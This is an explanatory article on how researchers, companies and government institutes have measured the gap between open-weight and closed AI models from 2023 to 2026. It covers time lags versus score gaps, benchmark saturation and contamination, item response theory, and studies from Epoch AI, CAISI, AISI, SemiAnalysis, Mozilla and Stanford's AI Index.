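# Published estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed AI models, 2023 to 2026

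## What a gap estimate measures

Some AI developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Others keep their models closed, running them on their own servers and selling access. Since 2023, research groups, companies and government institutes have tried to measure how far the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. Their estimates range from 2.2 months, the smallest gap recorded in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), to 22 months, the top of a range that the research organisation Epoch AI published in 2024, as cited in *Beyond the Binary* (2026). The 2.2-month estimate is for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model released in April 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, put the same model about 8 months behind. Both figures could be right, because "gap" has more than one meaning and the figures come from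 different tests.

### Open-weight and closed models

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's app or programming interface. As *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of AI use in science, points out, the open-weight label doesn't mean that the training data or code is available.

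The labels "open-weight" and "closed" apply to individual releases, and one company can have both kinds. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and released GPT-5, a closed model, two days later. A model can also start closed and become open-weight. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models in July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 but not yet released its weights, so AISI postponed testing it until the weights were available. A study that dates such a model from its announcement will find a shorter lag than one that dates it from the release of its weights.

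Many people call open-weight models "open source", which overstates what users get. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition for software, has a separate definition for AI. It requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Users must also be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The definition does not require the data themselves, a compromise that remains contested, according to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026). Few well-known models meet it. Meta's Llama models have a restrictive licence and come without training code, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included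 the required information about training data. Gap studies, including some with "open source" in the title, generally count any model with downloadable weights, because missing data information does not change a model's test score.

The closed frontier, against which open-weight models are compared, is the best score that any publicly available closed model has reached by a given date. Epoch AI warns that its estimates may understate the true gap because laboratories withhold some of what they have for safety, commercial and competitive reasons. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) instead defines a frontier for each country, which includes any model that beats every earlier model from that country's developers. The strongest Chinese models in CAISI's tests are open-weight and the strongest American ones are closed, so comparing the two countries is nearly the same in practice as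 comparing open-weight and closed models.

### Score gap and time lag

The gap between open-weight and closed models can be expressed in two basic ways. The score gap is the difference between the best closed score and the best open-weight score on a given date, in points or per cent. The time lag is how long before that date a closed model first reached the same score as the best open-weight model.

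| Release date | Model | Access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | C1 | closed | 40 |
| July, year 1 | C2 | closed | 44 |
| January, year 2 | C3 | closed | 48 |
| January, year 2 | O1 | open-weight | 40 |
| April, year 2 | C4 | closed | 56 |
| July, year 2 | C5 | closed | 68 |
| October, year 2 | O2 | open-weight | 56 |

In January of year 2, the best closed model scores 48 and the best open-weight model scores 40, a score gap of 8 points. Closed models first reached 40 a year earlier, with C1, so the time lag is 12 months. By October, the best closed score is 68 and the best open-weight score is 56, so the score gap has grown to 12 points. Closed models first reached 56 in April, with C4, so the time lag has shrunk to 6 months. The score gap has grown by half while the time lag has halved, so two newspapers could correctly report opposite trends.

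The closed frontier's change of speed produces this result. It rose by 8 points in the whole of the first year and by 20 in the next six months. When the frontier moves fast, a given number of points corresponds to less time. If closed scores rise along a straight line, the conversion is a simple division:

time lag = score gap ÷ points the closed frontier gains per month

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) make this kind of conversion in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* when they compare leading laboratories. On their scale, the frontier rises by about 0.55 units a year, and the top ten models lie within about 0.2 units of one another. Dividing that spread by the annual rise gives a little over four months.

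The time lag also depends on the day of measurement. Just before O2 comes out, the best open-weight model is still O1, which scores 40 points, and closed models reached 40 points 21 months earlier. The next day, with O2 out, the lag is 6 months. The lag grows by a day every day between open releases, then drops when the next one comes out. *How far behind is open-source AI?* plots each record-setting open model at its release, when the lag is shortest. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day in a period, which will usually give a higher figure for the same releases and scores.

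Real scores seldom match as neatly as those in the table. Suppose O1 had scored 42, above C1 and below C2. The gap would be 12 months if we matched O1 to C1, the closed model it clearly beat, but 6 months if we matched it to C2, the first closed model to score 42 or more. Every study of time lags therefore needs a matching rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up with an earlier closed one, and the choice of rule can affect the estimate as much as the data.

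### Looking back and looking ahead

The time lag is backward-looking, since it measures how long ago closed models first reached the level that open-weight models have now. Policymakers and companies often want to know the forward-looking lag, which is how long open-weight models will take to reach the level closed models have today.

The two lags differ in the table. In January of year 2, the backward-looking lag was 12 months. The closed frontier stood at 48, and the first open-weight model to score at least 48 was O2, in October, so the forward-looking lag was 9 months. Nobody could have known that in January. In October the forward-looking lag is again unknown. The closed frontier is at 68, no open-weight model has come near it, and C5 is three months old, so it is clear only that the wait for 68 points will be longer than three months.

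Past data give forward-looking lags only for levels that open-weight models have already reached. O2 passed three closed models on the same day: C2 after 15 months, C3 after 9 and C4 after 6. Those waits average 10 months, although the time lag on that day is 6. If an analyst estimates the current wait without counting unfinished waits, the average omits the levels that are hardest for open-weight models to reach.

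If closed and open-weight scores each rise at a constant rate, the backward-looking lag is the score gap divided by the rate at which closed models improved, and the forward-looking lag is the same gap divided by the rate at which open-weight models will improve. For example, if the gap is 12 points, the closed frontier has gained 4 points a month, and open-weight models go on to gain 2 points a month, the backward-looking lag is 3 months and the forward-looking lag is 6. The two lags are equal only if open-weight models improve as fast as closed models did.

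The distinction matters in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The institute found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. It described the gap as preparation time for cyber defenders, who can use the strongest closed systems before attackers get something similar without safeguards. But defenders need to know how long open-weight models will take to match today's closed models, and the institute measured how long today's open-weight models took to match earlier ones. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen, and it cautioned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. Defenders could therefore have more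 or less than 4 to 7 months, depending on how quickly open-weight models match those jumps.

### Benchmarks and how they fail

Most of the scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. A benchmark can measure a gap only while models still score differently on it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that any model has reached. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they examined were saturated. On a saturated benchmark, the score gap nearly disappears, whatever the real difference between the models. For example, in CAISI's results, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 98.6% on 30 school competition problems in mathematics, and the closed GPT-5.5 scored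 100%. On PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, and it raises the model's score without improving its ability. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that every frontier model it tested could reproduce either the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark made of real software bugs. Contamination of both open and closed models may have little effect on a gap estimate, but the estimate becomes misleading if one side has had more exposure to the test or has trained harder on similar questions.

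A private test is a benchmark whose makers do not publish the questions, so that developers cannot train on them directly. PortBench is one. ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, has a "semi-private" set, some of whose tasks outside parties may have seen. Epoch AI points to evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests than closed models do, plausibly because open-weight developers tune more aggressively to public tests. If so, estimates based only on public benchmarks will understate the gap. Akhtar and colleagues found that keeping questions private made little difference to how quickly benchmarks saturate, but the evidence is thin because only four of their 60 benchmarks were private.

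### Item response theory

Saturation also prevents any single benchmark from covering several years of progress. Ho and colleagues point out that the early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. The much later o1 and o3 would both score nearly perfectly on WinoGrande, an older and easier test. To compare models this far apart in capability, analysts need to combine easy and hard tests on one scale.

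Item response theory (IRT) is a statistical method for doing that. Psychologists developed it for exams in which both the students' ability and the questions' difficulty are unknown. In the simplest version, which CAISI uses, each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is exactly one half.

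Two hypothetical models, A and B, have abilities of 2 and 0. On a task of difficulty 1, A succeeds with probability σ(1), or 73%, and B with probability σ(−1), or 27%. On an easier task of difficulty −2, A succeeds 98% of the time and B 88%. The difference in success rates falls from 46 percentage points to 10, although neither model has changed.

The odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal e^(θ − δ). A's odds are therefore e² times B's, or about 7.4 times, on both the easy task and the harder one. This constant ratio makes a common scale possible.

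CAISI reports abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. Multiplying θ by about 174 gives a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, because 400 ÷ 174 is about 2.3 and e^2.3 is about 10. A model with that lead solves 50% of tasks (odds of 1 to 1) where the weaker model solves 9% (1 to 10), 91% (10 to 1) where the weaker model solves 50%, and 99% (100 to 1) where the weaker model solves 91%. A 200-point lead multiplies the odds by the square root of ten, a little over three.

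Analysts infer ability and difficulty from a record of which models solved which tasks, by finding the values that best reproduce that record. The models don't all need to have been given the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough to link them. Ho and colleagues use whole benchmarks instead of single tasks and add a slope for each benchmark, but their formula has the same form.

The scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each θ − δ unchanged, and so every prediction stays the same. Analysts have to choose both the zero and the size of a point. Eight points on Epoch AI's index and eight on CAISI's scale are therefore quite different amounts, and the two share a unit only after they are converted into months.

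IRT in this form also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues say this is untrue but assume it for simplicity. A model that is strong in mathematics and weak at long software tasks gets an intermediate ability estimate that depends on the mix of tests. When CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro, it gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The model scored within a few points of the best closed models on the mathematics tests, so giving mathematics more weight would have brought its rating closer to theirs.

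## Dating when open models reach closed models' benchmark scores

The most direct way to measure the lag is to choose a score on one benchmark and calculate the time between when a closed model first reached it and when an open-weight model first did. Other scores and benchmarks usually give different lags, so most of the work is deciding which to trust and how to combine them.

### Epoch AI's report of 2024

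Epoch AI published an early estimate of this kind in November 2024. According to TIME, Epoch's researchers analysed hundreds of notable models released since 2018 and measured the top ones on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. They also compared the computing power used to train the models, which had historically been a good guide to ability. However, more efficient algorithms sometimes let an open-weight model match a closed one with less computing power.

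A team led by Ben Cottier found that open-weight models had trailed closed models by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Cottier summarized the lag as about one year. The team's main example was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, which matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4 came out.

The summary figure of "about one year" is near the middle of the range, but the longest lag is about four times the shortest. This difference matters because Epoch AI meant the estimate to show policymakers and AI companies how long they would have to study new abilities before those abilities appeared in models that anyone could download. On the task with the shortest lag, someone who planned for a year would have had less than six months.

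The report also said the lag could shrink further if Meta released the weights of Llama 4, then in development, as most people expected. According to *Beyond the Binary*, Epoch AI expected the gap to close rapidly. The lag shrank within months, but Meta had little to do with it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight R1 model in January 2025. Meta released the first Llama 4 models, also open-weight, in April 2025, and they fell short of expectations. In 2026, researchers compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, then repeated the analysis with only Chinese open-weight models. The results were almost the same back to July 2024, so Llama 4 can rarely, if ever, have been the first open model to reach a closed model's score.

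The range of 5 to 22 months was still being used after the models behind it were out of date. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It called this consistent with the older range for open-weight models of any size. But the best open-weight model of any size cannot be further behind than the best small one on the same tests, since the small one is also a candidate. On the tests Epoch AI used in 2025, the lag was therefore a year at most, and the upper half of the old range no longer applied.

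### Seventeen benchmarks and about 110 crossings

The 2026 study of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, is the most thorough application of the method. Most of its data came from a public collection of scores that Epoch AI maintains. The researchers, who run one of the private benchmarks, also checked the source of every score.

| | One independent tester ran all models under comparable conditions | Scores come partly from developers or outside submissions, or have another caveat |
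|---|---|---|
| Public | GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME | GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, Terminal-Bench, Humanity's Last Exam |
| Private | WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR time horizons | FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4, FictionLiveBench, ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 |

On most benchmarks, the study sets a threshold at every 5 percentage points (5%, 10%, 15% and so on). Each data point is the time from when the first closed model reached a threshold to when the first open-weight model did. The thresholds for ARC-AGI-2 are closer together because several models scored within a narrow range. The thresholds for METR's benchmark are in minutes because that benchmark measures the length of the tasks a model can complete.

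For example, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. It was the first model to reach several benchmark score thresholds. The open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 reached several of the same thresholds when it came out on 20 January 2025, 130 days (about 4.3 months) later.

The researchers assigned this 4.3-month gap to January, when the wait ended, rather than September, when it began. This makes the measure backward-looking and keeps unfinished waits from distorting the most recent part of the chart.

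The study leaves out any line that no open-weight model has reached yet. If the same two models cross several lines on the same benchmark, it counts the pair once, so that one large jump doesn't put the same wait on the chart several times. Few benchmarks have scores for every major model, so the first model recorded crossing a line may not have been the first that could have. The study therefore also excludes crossings where, in the researchers' judgement, an untested model would probably have changed the wait significantly.

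Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic, made these judgements and wrote out its reasons. The researchers reviewed them and overruled some, each time to include a data point they thought the model had been too cautious about. They published the data, code and reasons, so anyone who disagrees with a decision can reverse it and see what changes. There are 110 data points across 17 benchmarks, or six or seven per benchmark over about three years, so a few reversals could move the estimate for any one period.

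In spring 2026, open models' estimated lag behind closed models was 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. On both, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since.

### What the method counts

The researchers interpret the figure for private tests to mean that the best open-weight models perform about as well as the best closed models did 8 to 10 months earlier. The method measures something slightly different, which is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model reaching it. One open-weight release can reach several such scores at once, even if closed models first reached them at very different times.

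Epoch AI's dated scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, illustrate this. Llama 3.1 405B scored 51%, so it passed both 45% and 50% on its release date, 23 July 2024. Among closed models, Gemini 1.5 Pro had reached 45% in February and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had passed 50% on 20 June.

| Line | First closed model | Release date | Wait until Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Gemini 1.5 Pro (45%) | 15 February 2024 | 5.2 months |
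| 50% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (56%) | 20 June 2024 | 1.1 months |

The time lag on this test was 1.1 months, while the average of the two waits is a little over 3 months. Both numbers are fairly uncertain. GPT-4o, released on 13 May, scored 49%. If it had scored one percentage point higher, about two more questions on a test of this size, the shorter wait would have been 2.3 months instead of 1.1. Epoch AI lists a spread of about 2.6 points for GPT-4o's score, so a second run could easily have produced that extra point.

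The effect is larger when an open-weight model makes a big jump. When the study came out, DeepSeek V4 Pro had no official score on ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test, but CAISI had measured it at 46%. An official score at that level would have ended waits that began with Grok 4 in July 2025 and with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. V4 Pro came out in late April 2026, so the waits would have lasted about nine and a half months for Grok 4 and about five for the other two. Both lengths would count under the researchers' rules, although V4 Pro would have been only five months behind the frontier on that test.

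Their reason for counting the long waits is sound, because those delays did happen and leaving them out would make open-weight models look faster than they were. But counting them tends to make the 8 to 10 months longer than a time lag computed from the same scores. The difference should be greatest on benchmarks that rarely test open-weight models, including many private ones, because each new result then crosses more score thresholds at once.

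### Why private tests show a longer lag

The study's most important result is that the lag is almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. The two groups share no benchmarks, yet the lag rises and falls in much the same way on both. This suggests that public benchmarks still provide some information about the trend, even if they give the wrong length for the lag.

The researchers attribute this to some mixture of contamination and training aimed at the public tests. Both can also affect closed models, so the explanation holds only if at least one affects open-weight models more.

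The newsletter Interconnects presumes that the leading Chinese open-weight developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American closed ones, because they want to appear to be right behind the best closed models. It also says it is naive to attribute their standing to overfitting alone, since the models are strong and do unexpectedly well on many obscure tests. Epoch AI similarly warned in 2025 that developers of small open-weight models were more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, and that the lag in real use might be longer.

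WeirdML, which tests whether models can solve unusual machine-learning problems by writing code, is one of the benchmarks where open-weight models are furthest behind. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 analysis of WeirdML alone, finds that it took more than a year for an open model, Llama 3.1 405B, to match GPT-4's performance. R1 came out 4.3 months after o1-preview and matched it on some benchmarks, but it did not catch up on WeirdML, so the gap there is longer than 4.3 months. Some of the widest gaps in CAISI's results are also on its private tests.

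All this fits the explanation but doesn't rule out others, and the researchers describe several ways the private figure could be too high.

Where an open-weight model runs can affect its measured lag. The maker of a private test can't send its questions to a Chinese developer's own servers without risking that the developer keeps them. Many testers therefore rent the model from another company that promises to store nothing. The WeirdML researchers do this, as do METR and Epoch AI for their private tests. These companies run the downloaded weights with their own software, and setup mistakes can make the model slightly worse than the one its developer released. Testers can catch a bad failure by comparing several hosts, but a small loss is hard to notice. The weakened model will match a closed model's score later or not at all, which makes the measured lag too long.

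A closed model has no substitute host, so testers have to send the questions to its developer. ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 are only "semi-private" because companies have received their questions through the API. OpenAI has also had access to problems from FrontierMath. If closed developers gained anything from this, their models reached the benchmark scores earlier, which also lengthens the lag. Keeping a test private can favour closed models both by sending open-weight models to inferior hosts and by showing the questions to closed developers.

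Luck also favors the side with more models on a benchmark, because the first model to cross a line is often one whose score happened to come out high, and more models mean more chances at a lucky score. Suppose that several models each have a true score of 48%, and that chance moves a measured score by about 3 points in either direction. Each model then has a 25% chance of scoring 50% or more. The chance that at least one reaches 50% is 44% for two open-weight models and 95% for ten closed ones, so the closed side will probably get there first even though all twelve models are equally good. The researchers acknowledge that most benchmarks test more closed models than open-weight ones, but they did not correct for it.

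Comparable scores are also scarce. The researchers did not add CAISI's result for V4 Pro to the official ARC-AGI-2 scores because CAISI runs the test under different conditions. CAISI measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 63%, compared with an official score of about 69%, and GPT-5.5 at 79%, compared with 85%. These differences are larger than the distance between two lines on most of the study's benchmarks. Mixing the two sources could make an open-weight model appear to reach a line months late only because its score came from a stricter test.

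The kind of task may also affect the lag. When the researchers grouped the benchmarks by subject, reasoning tests had a clearly longer lag than the others, but all three reasoning tests were private. Open-weight models could be further behind on them because the questions are secret or because the models are weaker at that sort of reasoning, and the data don't show which. The researchers think secrecy matters more.

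Some scores on public benchmarks come from the developers themselves. Developers' own technical reports supply about 70% of the results for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and most scores for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A single outside team ran the official scores for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, but the scores for open-weight models are largely self-reported. Developers tend to choose settings that suit their model. If an open-weight developer reports a flattering score and an independent tester measures its closed rival, the estimated lag will be too short, even if nobody has trained on the questions.

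The first column of the table above allows a cleaner comparison because one tester ran every model on all six benchmarks, three public and three private. If the lag on the private benchmarks were still nearly twice as long, differences in scoring could not explain it, but differences in hosting or subject matter could. Epoch AI's three public tests cover mathematics and science, while the three private ones involve trick questions, unusual code and long tasks.

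Open-weight developers have probably targeted public tests to some extent, but that may not account for the whole difference. Most of the known faults in the private data make the estimated lag too long, while those in the public data probably make it too short. Nobody has measured how much each contributes, so 4 to 6 months and 8 to 10 months are better read as rough lower and upper bounds on the lag in test performance. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a newer estimate between these bounds, a lag of about 7 months on a visual reasoning test that Epoch AI published in September 2026. The test uses 60 photographs of IKEA furniture under assembly.

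The researchers suspect that the lag is longer in practical work than even the private tests show. Both open and closed developers train on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and benchmarks consist mostly of such tasks. The large closed developers probably have more varied data and more business customers who report problems, and their reputations depend less on benchmark scores. The researchers label this as speculation, which they can't test because all their data comes from benchmarks.

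### New benchmarks for each era

Benchmarks saturate, so a study that covers several years has to move from old ones to new ones. With the line-crossing method, this happens automatically. MMLU has crossings in the early years, until no lines are left to cross, while ARC-AGI-2 has them only later. The disadvantage is that a change in the trend may come from a change in the tests. Some of the study's data for 2023 and 2024 is self-reported, and its later data is mostly of better quality, so its early and recent lags are not entirely comparable.

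In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis in August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that one set of tests should never cover the whole history of language models, because people design a benchmark to separate the models of their own time and lose interest once developers have saturated it. They divide that history into three eras: early scaling, from 2022 to 2024, then reasoning, then agentic models, which carry out long tasks by themselves. For each era they chose the leading open and closed models and a handful of tests, and combined the results into one score.

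The first era's tests were GSM8K, HumanEval, TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro, which consist of word problems, short programming exercises, and factual and knowledge questions. Llama 2 70B, which Cloutier and colleagues call the first open model to approach the frontier, had a combined score of 39.9 in 2023, against 75.7 for the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 3.1 405B reached 86 in July 2024. By the end of the era, DeepSeek V3 had 94.1 and GPT-4o had 95.5. At that point the tests barely distinguished open-weight models from closed ones, so an analyst who kept using them would have concluded that the gap had closed.

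The gap reopened almost at once, when OpenAI released the full version of its reasoning model o1 in December 2024. According to Epoch AI, o1 beat Phi-4, then the best downloadable model on these tests, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. R1 was released the following month. Cloutier and colleagues see a cycle in which a closed developer makes an advance and pulls ahead, then other companies work out what it did, partly by training on its models' outputs, and catch up.

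The main finding is that in each era, open-weight models matched the era's first closed model in half the time it took in the previous era.

This catch-up time is different from the time lag. It runs from the first closed model of an era to the first open-weight model that equals it, by which time closed developers have usually released something better. A shorter catch-up time therefore doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap to the current frontier. Suppose one era lasts 24 months and open-weight models match its first model after 16, and the next lasts 12 months and they match its first model after 8. The catch-up time has halved, but open-weight models have still spent two thirds of each era below the level at which it began.

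Three eras also allow only two comparisons, and the third era was still under way when Cloutier and colleagues wrote. They drew the boundaries afterwards, knowing which models had turned out to matter. If they had started the reasoning era with the full o1 instead of o1-preview, its catch-up time would have been almost three months shorter. They acknowledge that they chose models subjectively and picked benchmarks partly by taste and popularity. They kept Humanity's Last Exam despite its known errors because it had defined the reasoning era and nothing similar could replace it.

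Their testing was more careful than most. They ran most of the scores themselves, using the software and hardware current at each open-weight model's release and the settings its developer recommended. This avoids much of the uncertainty about outside hosts in the 17-benchmark study. They tested fixed versions of closed models so later updates could not affect the result. Where experts disagreed about which closed model was best, as with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, they tested both.

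A combined score can hide large differences between its parts. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), by the AI company Doubleword, bases its date on the overall index published by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. The lag on that index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and Doubleword fitted a straight line to the decline and extended it to zero. Doubleword also calculated the lag separately on 18 of Artificial Analysis's measures, and the average stayed flat at just under 5 months. The lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while on most other measures it rose moderately. The separate measures therefore give little support for the projection, because the fall was largely confined to coding. In October 2026, less than two months before the predicted date, Epoch AI still found the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind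 on hacking tasks.

### Mozilla's estimate from task lengths

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data in September 2026 and estimated that open-weight models lag closed models by 4.4 months. In its fit, the time horizon of closed models is 1.74 times that of open-weight models and doubles every 5.5 months. A factor of 1.74 is 0.8 of a doubling, which takes 4.4 months at that rate.

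Mozilla calls the calculation a "simplified reproduction", and the calculation's other results are a reason for caution. In the fit, the horizon of open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would reach today's closed level in 3.1 months and overtake closed models in about 11 months. METR has also tested few open-weight models. It measured a horizon of about an hour for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model released in November 2025. That is roughly the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier.

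## Human votes and the Stanford AI Index

A benchmark needs questions with answers that can be checked, but many requests people make of chatbots, such as for a cover letter or advice about a quarrel, have no such answer. To compare models on these requests, researchers ask a person or another AI model which of two answers is better. An early, widely repeated claim that an open-weight model had nearly caught up with closed models was based on such judgements, as are the headline figures for the gap in recent editions of Stanford University's AI Index.

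### Vicuna and the imitation models

The early claim was about Vicuna-13B, a model released in March 2023 by LMSYS, a group of students and professors from Berkeley and several other universities. They trained Meta's LLaMA model further on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT. The extra training cost about $300. In *Vicuna* (2023), the post that announced the model, the team claimed that it had more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

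The test behind that figure had 80 questions in eight categories, including role play, mathematics and rough estimation. GPT-4 wrote the questions under the team's direction and also judged the answers. For each question, it received two chatbots' answers together and scored each answer out of 10, so the highest possible total for a chatbot was 800.

| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total |
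|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

Vicuna's 638 points are 92% of ChatGPT's 693. However, Vicuna's own total ranged from 638 to 704 depending on the opponent, so GPT-4 was partly marking each answer against the one beside it. GPT-4 also seldom gave very low marks. LLaMA, which had no training in following instructions, still earned 74% of Vicuna's total, so the 92% understates the gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT. In the same test, GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal to or better than ChatGPT's on only 45% of the questions. LMSYS put an asterisk on the 90% in the post's title, called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics and code.

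Two months later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* whether training a model on ChatGPT's answers gave it ChatGPT's abilities. They cited Vicuna's 90% as one of the claims they wanted to check, but they did not test Vicuna itself. They trained their own imitation models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Much of this text came from ShareGPT, as had much of Vicuna's training data.

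About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. Three workers rated each pair, and the majority decided the result. They rated about 70% of the imitation answers as good as ChatGPT's or better, which would suggest the gap had nearly closed.

On tests with right answers, by contrast, the imitation training did not raise LLaMA's scores. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fell from 20 to 15 and the smaller one from 17 to 10, while ChatGPT scored 31. The imitation models also did not improve on MMLU, the general knowledge test, or on the programming exercises in HumanEval.

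The imitation models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA did the same 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation model 81% of the time. ChatGPT itself used a list again in a second answer 83% of the time, so that imitation model had little left to learn about when to use lists. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. A crowd worker can quickly see that an answer is well organised and confident, but has to look up the facts to find out whether it is right. When Gudibande and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge, it did no better, and its ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers'.

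The researchers acknowledge that ChatGPT may have seen some of the test questions during training, which would make the gap look too wide. This would not explain why LLaMA's own score fell. The human comparison also left out coding, where the models had not improved, because crowd workers could not have judged coding prompts reliably.

Narrow imitation worked much better. Training the same LLaMA model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to trivia questions like those in the test raised its score to 27, close to ChatGPT's 31. A developer could therefore close most of the gap on one benchmark without closing it elsewhere, just as it could win over raters without making its model's answers more accurate.

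### From votes to ratings

In 2023 LMSYS launched Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, to collect human votes on a much larger scale. Anyone can visit the website, type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Visitors write new prompts every day, so developers cannot simply train models on a fixed set of answers. There is also no maximum score for the best models to reach.

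Counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, which has the same form as the item response formula but puts a second model in the place of the task. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first should win a share of votes equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−(R₁ − R₂)/400))

with each tie counting as half a win. Only the difference between the ratings matters. Equal models get 50% each, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%.

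### Three editions of the AI Index

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the AI Index every year. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* compared the best closed and best open models on ten benchmarks in early January 2024. The closed model led on all ten, with a median advantage of 24.2%.

| Benchmark | Best closed | Best open | Closed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
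| GSM8K | 97.0% | 93.3% | 4.0% |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,252 | 1,149 | 9.0% |
| MMMU | 59.4% | 51.1% | 16.2% |
| HELM | 0.96 | 0.82 | 17.1% |
| SWE-bench | 4.80% | 3.97% | 20.9% |
| MMLU | 90.0% | 70.6% | 27.5% |
| MATH | 84.3% | 60.4% | 39.6% |
| GPQA | 41.0% | 29.1% | 40.9% |
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 62.2% | 54.8% |
| AgentBench | 4.01 | 0.96 | 317.7% |

The median of the ten values is 24.2%, the average of the fifth and sixth, which are 20.9% on SWE-bench and 27.5% on MMLU. These are relative differences, so similar values can correspond to very different gaps in percentage points. The 20.9% on SWE-bench is less than one percentage point, because both models failed at least 95% of the tasks, while the 27.5% on MMLU is 19 percentage points. On GSM8K the closed model's advantage is only 4.0%, but the open model got 6.7% of the problems wrong, more than twice the closed model's 3.0%.

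Some of the closed scores also reflect techniques added to the underlying model. AgentCoder, a system built on GPT-4, achieved the 96.3% on HumanEval. Google obtained Gemini Ultra's 90% on MMLU with a prompting technique that other developers did not use, as Stanford HAI pointed out a year later.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) dropped the median and took its headline figure from Chatbot Arena alone. The closed lead on Arena fell from 8.04% in early January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025, when the best closed model had a rating of 1,385 and the best open-weight model 1,362. Between the two editions, the headline gap fell from 24.2% to 1.7% in about a year. More than two thirds of that drop comes from the change of measure, since Arena already had one of the smallest gaps among the ten benchmarks.

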